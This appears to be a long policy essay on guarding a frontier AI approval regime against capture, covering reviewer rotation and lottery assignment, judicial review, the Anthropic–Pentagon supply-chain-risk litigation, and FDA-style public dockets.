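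The commission's threat to revoke a private regulator's license is credible while each regulator has only a few clients. But if four of the five leading laboratories used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it. A laboratory could then be safer from lawsuits with a popular, lax regulator than with a strict one that had no other clients.

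The broader objection to Ball's plan is that it moves the capture problem to whoever licenses the evaluators. He calls the licensing commission "the source of all authority vested in the private governance organizations". An industry that captured it could get lenient bodies licensed, and a faction could use it to threaten a body that had certified an enemy's models. In the federal version, Ball would fill the commission with agency heads and people appointed by the president and Congress. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire all of its members, and Congress couldn't appoint any members itself if they exercised executive power.

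California has simplified part of this design. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, as the source of the bill. In January the bill included a special AI commission, but the final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. The law doesn't offer developers the legal protection that Ball wanted.

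Capturing a licensor is less useful to a faction than capturing an approver. Under Ball's plan, a developer without a certificate can still release its model and risk being sued, so a faction that captures the licensing commission can increase that legal risk but can't forbid the release. For the same reason, an honest commission can't stop the release of a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but the same Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they were independent of the Secretary.

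## Rotating and randomly assigning reviewers

Most proposals for outside evaluation let a developer choose its evaluator and keep the same one for years. Inside an approval agency, one reviewer could also handle every model from the same developer. Rotation moves reviewers to a different developer after a set time, while random assignment chooses them by lottery. Both make it harder for a developer and a reviewer to build a relationship in which favors are returned, but they work best with a large pool of reviewers, which frontier AI doesn't have.

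### Why a corrupt deal needs a future

A reviewer and a developer who trade favors can't ask a court to enforce the bargain. If the developer pays first, the reviewer could keep the payment and still write an honest report. The prospect of further payments gives the reviewer a reason to keep the bargain.

Suppose each favor is worth *f* to the reviewer and each lenient report costs him *e*, mostly in the risk of exposure. If he expects to review *m* more of the developer's models, cheating the developer now saves him *e* but loses him about *m*(*f* − *e*) later. He keeps his side of the bargain when

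*f* ≥ *e*(1 + 1/*m*).

In the earlier example of a hidden test result, the official's expected penalty was $1 million and the developer's best offer was worth $10 million to him. A reviewer who expects to see eleven more of the developer's models would accept a favor worth about $1.1 million, and one who expects to see only one more would accept $2 million. The reviewer's price exceeds the developer's best offer only when *m*, the number of further models he expects to see, is below one ninth, so he would have to be very unlikely to review for that developer again.

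Rotation also brings in a successor, who may find what the first reviewer hid. If that doubles the risk of exposure, *e* doubles, and so does the price of a deal.

Neither effect helps much against the promise of a job. The reviewer does the favor first and has to trust the developer to hire them later. The developer keeps its word partly so that other reviewers will believe its next promise, and those reviewers can see whom it hires no matter how often the agency rotates them.

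### Bribery in the laboratory

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) compared fixed and changing pairs of players, mostly students, in a bribery game at the University of Bonn. One player, the firm, could offer up to nine units of money to the other, the official, who received triple the amount if he accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid each of them 36 units, and a damaging one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 units from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The neutrally worded instructions didn't mention bribery.

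In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs played this bribery game for 30 rounds. Abbink then had 54 new players change partners at random every round. The average offer was 1.65 units, compared with 2.93 in the fixed pairs, and the share of damaging decisions was 14.3 percent, compared with 43.3 percent. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favor when partners changed.

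Each firm dealt with only three officials, so it met the same one about every third round, but the players didn't know how small their pool was and couldn't recognize each other. AI reviewers and developers would know whom they were dealing with, so rotation would probably work less well for them than it did in Bonn. The experiment also left out the costs of rotation, such as training people for new jobs.

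In later experiments, the effects of rotation were more consistent for officials than for firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer damaging decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favors less often to strangers than to regular partners. German firms seemed to expect this and offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes.

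### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factories hired and paid the auditors, but no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. This rotation rule didn't keep the audits honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who took the same measurements found that 59 percent did.

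Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups in 2009. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers chose an auditor for each factory by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

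Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the legal pollution limits in about 29 percent of readings. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water and among the worst polluters, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

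The experiment can't show how much of this came from the lottery, because every factory in the second group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. A randomly chosen auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks his work, and even an auditor whose work is checked has a reason to be lenient if the factory decides whether to rehire him. The pay for accuracy probably contributed, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing.

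Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. An AI authority could copy all three, but it would find accuracy harder to reward because two honest teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers.

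### Mixed results from accounting

American listed companies must change the partner who leads their audit every five years, but they may keep the same accounting firm. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the years 2008 to 2014. Their sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audits didn't get worse the longer a partner stayed, and a new partner's fresh look helped little. Audit hours rose after a rotation while fees fell, which suggests that accounting firms paid for the new partner's learning. Firms also had incoming partners shadow the outgoing ones before the handover, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on the outgoing partner's blind spots.

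A study of China was more favorable. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found better audits around a rotation, with auditors making more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the successor's first. The increase in the last year is consistent with partners tidying up before a colleague sees their files.

China also lets an audit partner return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat these clients more favorably. A short absence may therefore interrupt a cozy relationship without ending it. CUHK Business School adds that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors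 cast doubt on the Chinese rule. A small field like AI testing would have the same problem.

### Inspectors, examiners and cooling-off periods

Several regulators limit how long their staff may oversee one company. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at the same nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotates the lead examiners of the largest national banks about every five years. Some customs services also move officers between offices at regular intervals, according to the anti-corruption research center U4.

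A cooling-off period deals with the job offers that rotation can't prevent. Senior federal bank examiners may not work for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the government. Congress passed this rule in 2004, after Riggs Bank in Washington hired the official who had led its federal examinations.

The same rule would restrict AI reviewers far more, because a reviewer who had tested models from all five leading laboratories in the past year couldn't join any of them. A year's delay may also fail to deter a laboratory that wants to repay a reviewer for a favor, since it can wait to make the hire. The delay may instead deter laboratories that want the reviewer's technical knowledge, which could be out of date by then.

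### Five developers and twelve reviewers

Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency has twelve qualified reviewers in four teams of three. If a lottery assigns each model to a team, a team that has just reviewed one developer's model has a 25 percent chance of getting that developer's next one. It has a 68 percent chance of reviewing that developer again within a year and a 90 percent chance within two.

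Over three years, a permanent team would review eleven more of the developer's models after the first, while a team chosen by lottery would review an average of 2.75 of them. By the earlier formula, using a lottery raises the price of a corrupt deal only from about $1.1 million to $1.4 million, far below the $10 million the developer could offer.

The agency could instead have the teams take turns, so that each one returns to a developer after exactly a year. But a developer that knew the schedule could hold back a doubtful model until a friendly team was due. To keep a team from reviewing a developer's next eight models (about two years), the agency would need nine teams, or 27 reviewers, and it may not be able to find that many.

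Longer postings increase the time before reviewers return to the same laboratory. If five teams of three, one at each laboratory, moved every three years, each team would spend twelve years away before returning to its first laboratory. But during its first posting, it would review twelve of that laboratory's models in a row, which would leave plenty of time for a deal or a friendship to develop.

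### Anthropic's proposed lottery

Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators, and suggests that a lottery could then assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. In the earlier example of evaluator shopping, a dangerous model has an 83 percent chance of passing if its developer consults five evaluators. The lottery would cut that chance to 30 percent.

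The framework also mentions cooling-off periods and a common industry fund to pay evaluators, so it contains much of the Gujarat package. It mainly lacks the unannounced recheck. Rechecking a fifth of 20 models a year would mean four extra reviews, a little less than one team's yearly work in the example above.

Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If only two or three earn a high rating, a developer will soon know them all. Whoever controls the ratings would also become a target for capture, as the licensing commission would in Ball's plan.

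### The case for permanent supervisors

Some people would rather have regulators stay with one laboratory and learn it well. In this approach, called continuous supervision, a dedicated team follows a company all year and can demand documents, attend internal meetings and question employees. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. There are few enough frontier AI developers to make such teams affordable.

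Supporters point out that a laboratory uses its most powerful models internally before submitting them for release, so a review tied to releases could miss the most dangerous period. A company can also prepare more easily for a standard test than for a supervisor who knows its projects and may ask about any of them.

Permanent supervisors would have wide discretion, work largely in secret and see the same people every day. These conditions favor the shared outlook that Kwak blamed for weak bank supervision before 2008. Rotation replaces experienced supervisors with newcomers who know less, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely capture is. Suppose an experienced supervisor finds 80 percent of serious flaws and a newcomer finds 60 percent. Suppose also that the experienced supervisor has a 20 percent chance of being captured and the newcomer has a 5 percent chance. If captured supervisors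 report nothing, the experienced supervisor reports 64 percent of serious flaws on average and the newcomer reports 57 percent. Rotation does better only if the experienced supervisor's risk of capture exceeds about 29 percent.

An agency could also combine rotation with random assignment. It might keep a team at each laboratory, replace a third of the team's members every year, and choose by lottery which other team rechecks its work.

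### When the head of the agency is the problem

Rotation gives very little protection against a faction that controls the agency's head, because all twelve reviewers in the example work for that person. In the Plan B case, the FDA's reviewers supported the application, but senior officials rejected it. Rotating CAISI's testers wouldn't have prevented the June 2026 order against Fable 5, since the Commerce Secretary could issue it without their agreement.

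A captured head could abuse rotation itself. Moving a strict reviewer away from a favored company, or a hostile one toward a company out of favor, would look like routine management. A lottery run from outside the agency would make this harder. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the factories could choose them. If the law also barred the head from replacing a reviewer before the review was finished, a faction couldn't pick someone to write the report it wanted, although the head could still overrule the report.

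## Judicial review of approvals and refusals

When the head of an agency overrules its reviewers, a court may be the only body that can make the agency explain why. Federal judges serve for life, so the president can't fire them, and few of them hope for a job at an AI laboratory. But a judge can act only when someone with the right kind of injury sues. A developer whose model the agency blocked has that injury, but people endangered by a wrongly approved model often don't, so courts check wrongful refusals better than wrongful approvals.

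### A developer's lawsuit, step by step

A developer would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. The developer first needs a final decision, one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The decision's form matters less. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated a social media post as final. In the post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government argued that he couldn't have meant this because he had no power to order it. Lin replied that this argument would put the most plainly unlawful orders beyond review.

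A phone call from the agency asking a developer to hold a model back would probably not count as a final decision, because the developer could legally refuse. An agency that never answers an application has made no final decision either. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge order the agency to end an unreasonable delay, but judges rarely do so quickly.

The developer also needs standing, which means an injury that the decision caused and that a court can remedy. Lost sales easily qualify.

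The judge then examines the administrative record, which is the evidence the agency had when it decided. There is normally no trial, and the agency can't rely on reasons it thought of later, so a hasty decision is hard to defend. In Anthropic's case, the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

Judges set a decision aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had decided that the belts would do little good but hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. A decision fails the test if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part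 of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by a difference of expert opinion. Otherwise the judge must uphold it, even if she would have decided differently. An AI approver that blocked one laboratory's model but cleared a rival's with the same test results would have to explain the difference.

Courts now defer less to agencies on questions of law. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means, which makes it harder for a captured approver to stretch its powers. But Congress can still leave a judgment to the agency by using a word such as "reasonable", and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within the limits of that grant. A law against models that pose an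 "unacceptable risk" would probably give the approver such discretion, so *Loper Bright* would do little to constrain the approver.

A developer that wins usually gets the decision set aside and sent back to the agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons. The APA doesn't provide damages, so the developer never recovers its lost sales. Its best hope is a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the decision during the case.

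### Who can sue over a bad approval

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to loosen restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctors, who neither took nor prescribed the drug, had no standing because the link between the FDA's decisions and any harm to them was too speculative. The doctors argued that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The Court answered that even if that were true, it wouldn't give them standing. The Court therefore never considered whether the FDA had made a mistake.

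People endangered by a frontier model would have a similar problem. If a wrongly approved model gave each of 340 million Americans an extra 1 in 10 million chance of dying this year, it would kill 34 of them on average, but nobody could say in advance who would die. Courts have sometimes accepted a small risk as an injury. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. The lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000, which implied that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get the disease. No one can calculate a figure like that for an AI-assisted attack, because the risk depends on what some criminal decides to do.

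Outsiders may also be unable to challenge a decision in court if they did not join the proceeding that led to it. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out Texas's challenge to a license for storing nuclear waste in the state, because Texas had commented on the application without becoming a party to the licensing proceeding. An AI law could let states and public interest groups join a proceeding from the start.

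It is even harder to make an agency withdraw a model it has already cleared. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A captured agency could therefore ignore reports of danger unless the statute said when it must act.

This asymmetry strengthens the case for requiring two approvers to agree. In the earlier example, the chances of a captured approval and a captured block were 20 percent each with a sole approver, and 4 and 36 percent with two. If courts reverse half of the captured blocks but only 5 percent of the captured approvals, because plaintiffs are scarce, the total falls from 40 percent under either rule to about 29 percent with a sole approver and 22 percent with two. A second approver makes captured blocks more common, but courts are most useful against those errors, provided that they rule in time.

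The asymmetry also gives officials a reason to approve doubtful models if they expect a lawsuit after every refusal and none after an approval.

Congress has tried to correct this in other fields with citizen suits, which let ordinary people sue a company that breaks the law or an agency that neglects a duty. The Clean Air Act has allowed them since 1970. But in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such plaintiffs still need a concrete injury of their own. So a citizen suit might get a model withdrawn after it had hurt somebody, but would do less to prevent the first injury.

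A rival developer is an easier plaintiff to find. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a station contest a competitor's license, reasoning that a business that stood to lose money might be the only one interested enough to point out the agency's errors. A rival laboratory would understand the technology and could afford the lawyers. But it might also attack a sound approval to delay a competitor, and it would keep quiet about a lax test that helped every laboratory.

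Another possibility is a public advocate, an official whose job is to argue for the public. California has an office that does this for customers of its regulated utilities. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire a federal advocate, and a court might refuse to settle a dispute between two officials who both answer to him. State attorneys general are better placed to sue if they can show harm to the state itself, such as an attack on its hospitals. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, so a state with its own approval law could let any resident sue.

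### When the reason is national security

Even a developer may have trouble getting a normal review of a security decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, exempts most of the department's work under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but it can't win just by showing that the decision was arbitrary. In the nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court called a claim that an agency exceeded its powers "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning that it rarely succeeds.

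Commerce can impose a license requirement with a letter to a single company. Mondaq reports that Commerce sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, and that Anthropic chose to cooperate over Fable 5 instead of suing. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and judges often dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to undo.

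Judges also defer more to officials on security when ordinary review is available, and the government may show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees. A judge who hears only one side's account of secret evidence will find it hard to spot the weak points. But courts don't have to rely on secret evidence. The Supreme Court based its decision on the public record when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025.

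### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The litigation over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk shows how much can depend on a few words in a statute. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two described earlier, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or to treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

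Anthropic refused publicly. After Trump's February 27 ban, the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws. On March 9, Anthropic sued over one in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit.

The California case concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin ruled that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not such an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was its distrust of the company. Lin found that officials had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a chance to respond. She permanently blocked that designation on August 27, but MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon may still lawfully choose another vendor.

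The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training restrictions into Claude to be manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage". He attributed the ban to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not a U.S. company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

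The two courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit found one and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic said in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

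Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing of Anthropic's case was likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that in early December the court declined to reconsider a ruling that had let the administration expand fast-track deportations. No decision on Anthropic's petition had been reported by then.

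For now, Anthropic has won under one law but is still banned from Pentagon work under the other. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, the government "only had to win once". If government action under each of two laws has a 40 percent chance of being upheld in court, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one action is upheld. An official with several overlapping powers is therefore harder to restrain than one would expect from any single case.

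### Threats, and whether a model is speech

Officials can break the law without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), New York's financial regulator allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. To identify coercion, judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

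An AI approval official who told a cloud provider to drop a laboratory because its chief executive had criticized the president would probably break this rule. But the laboratory would have to prove that the conversation took place, and even then the official might not have to pay damages. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Maria Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

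A request to delay a dangerous model is harder to challenge under *Vullo*, unless releasing a model is a form of speech. If it is, an approval regime is a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI involves many kinds of protected expression. An appeals panel came close to this view in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), when it ruled against export licensing of encryption source code. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

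One argument against treating a model's weights as protected speech is that people use them to run the model, and hardly anyone reads them to learn what the developer thinks. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. An approver that blocks a model for helping with cyberattacks will probably have a stronger case than one that objects to the model's politics.

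Courts could uphold licensing even if models are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system but described one that a state could lawfully use. The censor would have to promptly either license a film or go to court and prove that the film was unprotected speech. The court would then have to decide quickly.

### How fast judges act, and what they can judge

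Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon give some idea of the time a developer would need:

| Step | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|
| California court suspends the ban | 17 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend it | 30 |
| California court gives final judgment | 171 |
| D.C. Circuit decides, on an expedited schedule | 200 |

If Anthropic had sued over Fable 5 on the day of the order and the judge had acted as quickly as Lin, it would have won an injunction one day before Commerce lifted the controls. According to Chambers, Lin delayed her injunction for a week so that the government could appeal. With the same delay, an injunction over Fable 5 would have taken effect after the suspension had ended. Not every judge will grant an injunction. In April the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's losses a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington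 Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and gave more weight to military procurement in wartime.

Courts can move much faster when they want to. In June 1971 the government sued The New York Times to stop it from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case went through three levels of courts in 15 days.

Judges have more trouble with technical claims. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability was enough reason for the Pentagon to see a risk. Lin used the same fact against the government, because competitors' models are black boxes too. She could ask what made Anthropic different without understanding how Claude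 works. The judge in the Plan B case likewise compared the FDA's decision with its usual practice.

A judge can often detect unequal treatment without being an expert. Deciding whether a novel model is too dangerous is much harder, and in 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges are therefore unlikely to overrule an approver that is too lenient, or too harsh, with every developer.

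Judges have political leanings too, and Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008) that these leanings affected whether judges upheld agencies' decisions. In Anthropic's case, two Trump appointees ruled for the administration, but the dissenter was also a Republican appointee.

### Sue first or act first

Anthropic offers lawmakers two ways to divide power between an agency and the courts. The law could require the agency to sue for any remedy, or it could let the agency act first and allow the developer to challenge the order through expedited review. The first design resembles the system the Supreme Court described in *Freedman*.

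Lawmakers could allow either agency to act only on the closed list of violations mentioned earlier. The list covers missing reports or evaluations, findings of significant catastrophic risk, and evaluators who were unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. An equal-treatment rule would require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. In an emergency, an agency that normally has to sue could issue a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't specify the length of that period.

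If an evaluator reports that a released model can guide an attack on the power grid, an agency that doesn't need to go to court first can order the model withdrawn within hours. An agency that has to sue could get a temporary order the same day, but a cautious judge may want to hear from the developer, and the model stays available until she rules. A provisional order removes that delay. The closed list could cause a longer delay because it doesn't include warnings from another company's researchers, like Amazon's about Fable 5. The agency would have to wait for the developer or an evaluator to confirm the danger.

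A president might want to punish a laboratory whose models have passed every evaluation. If the agency has to sue before it can withdraw the models, they stay on the market while it tries to prove a violation that never happened. If it can withdraw them first, the laboratory loses sales from the first day and has to persuade a judge to let the models back on the market. The closed list should make that case easy, but it would still take time.

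A provisional order limits the damage from a bad decision. In the earlier example of informal pressure, each bad decision cost a company $500 million. If that loss comes from 100 days off the market, an order that lapses after 14 days cuts it to $70 million. The expected loss from refusing a demand falls from $100 million to $14 million, so the company can afford to resist many more demands. The law would also have to stop the agency from issuing a new order on the same evidence when the first one lapsed.

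The equal-treatment rule would have let a judge examine the dispute over whether Fable was more dangerous than the rival models the government left alone.

Aviation law already lets a regulator act first and face review afterward, on strict deadlines. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has two days to dispute that there is an emergency before the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule on that question within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. An AI law would do better to send such appeals to a court, because the president can probably fire the board's members.

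Anthropic's safeguards would bind only the new agency. A president who couldn't satisfy the closed list might still use export controls or procurement law, as the administration did in 2026, unless Congress restricted those powers too.

Neither design helps when a captured agency refuses to act, because the agency can decline to sue or to issue an order. Congress could let a state attorney general bring the case if the agency had done nothing within, say, ten days of an evaluator's warning and the state could show a threat to its own interests. A judge could easily tell whether the evaluator had found a significant risk, but only if the attorney general had been able to see the evaluator's report.

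## Public dockets, published reasons and disclosure of contacts

A public docket is the official file of evidence, comments, contacts and reasons behind a decision. It would let state attorneys general, journalists, rival laboratories and members of Congress check an AI approver's work and act on evaluators' reports that they otherwise wouldn't be allowed to read. But publishing too much could help someone misuse a model, and an open process mostly benefits the companies that can afford to take part in it.

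### Evidence, reasons, dissent and contacts

The evidence consists of test results, the developer's safety report and comments from outsiders. Publishing it can expose an approver who ignored a bad result or skipped a test, but it doesn't show how the approver weighed the results.

Written reasons state which facts the approver relied on and which standard it applied, so they can expose a standard that changes with the applicant. A record of internal dissent can show that an agency head overruled the staff. In the Plan B case, investigators learned a lot from the missing signatures of officials who would normally have signed. A log of meetings and calls with companies or politicians can reveal pressure that came just before the approver changed its position.

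Each kind of disclosure can mislead without the others. Suppose a White House aide phones the approver on Monday, and on Wednesday the approver clears a model that its staff had wanted to block because of a flaw. The contact log alone makes this look like interference. If the developer fixed the flaw on Tuesday, the test results in the docket will show that the approver had a legitimate reason to change course. If the flaw remained, people who read only a well-written set of reasons might never learn of the call.

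### Comparing rival developers

Approval rates alone are weak evidence of favoritism in a field with so few products. The captured approver in the earlier example cleared 40 percent of models from the president's friends and 10 percent from his enemies. If each group submits ten models, that is about four approvals for friends and one for enemies. If an honest agency approved five of the 20 models and the approvals fell at random between the two groups, friends would get at least four of the five approvals about 15 percent of the time.

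Published reasons can reveal bias when outsiders compare the decisions on just two models. If the agency blocks one laboratory's model for a test score that it accepted from another's, outsiders can see the inconsistency without waiting for a lawsuit. An official who invents a lenient reason to help a favored laboratory also has to apply it to laboratories the official dislikes, or explain why not.

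Publishing reasons works only if every decision covers the same points in the same units. Outsiders need to know which danger the agency considered, which tests it ran, what the model scored, what limit applied and how much the safeguards reduced the risk. They need these facts for approvals as well as blocks, because nobody complains about a wrongful approval. Anthropic wants the agency to treat equivalent models equally, but its framework doesn't require the agency to publish its reasons, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether it does.

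### Drug approvals and refusals

Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to publish its file on each approved drug that contains a new active ingredient. The file includes the reviewers' reports and a summary of their disagreements. Managers may not alter a reviewer's report once it is final.

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, based mainly on a study of 12 boys. The agency's reviewers thought the evidence was too weak, but Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug center, overruled them. One reviewer, Ellis Unger, appealed to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA published the whole argument along with the approval, so patients, doctors and insurers could read the dissent.

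The agency was much more secretive about drugs it refused. It explained each refusal in a "complete response letter" to the company, which then decided how much to tell the public. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14 percent, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. When the agency asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy, companies left out the request about 40 percent of the time, the FDA says.

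On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, which explain why it declined to approve a drug application. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most were already public because the drugs had later won approval. The bigger change came on September 4, when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish new letters promptly, with company names but without trade secrets.

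Some companies objected to the FDA's release of rejection letters. Capricor said the agency had given it no warning and had misinterpreted its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reported that a drug company petitioned the FDA in April 2026 to stop the releases or, failing that, to provide notice, ten days to object and a written answer to any objection. The FDA paused the releases that month, then posted 14 more letters in July. By November 12 it appeared to have paused them again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

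There are possible explanations other than industry pressure. The FDA's own rules treat the existence of an application as confidential. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes the agency's former chief of staff, Elizabeth Jungman, calling the publication of some letters "just not legal". The policy's main champion, Commissioner Marty Makary, left in May. An earlier commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had considered publishing the letters but decided that redacting them would take too many people.

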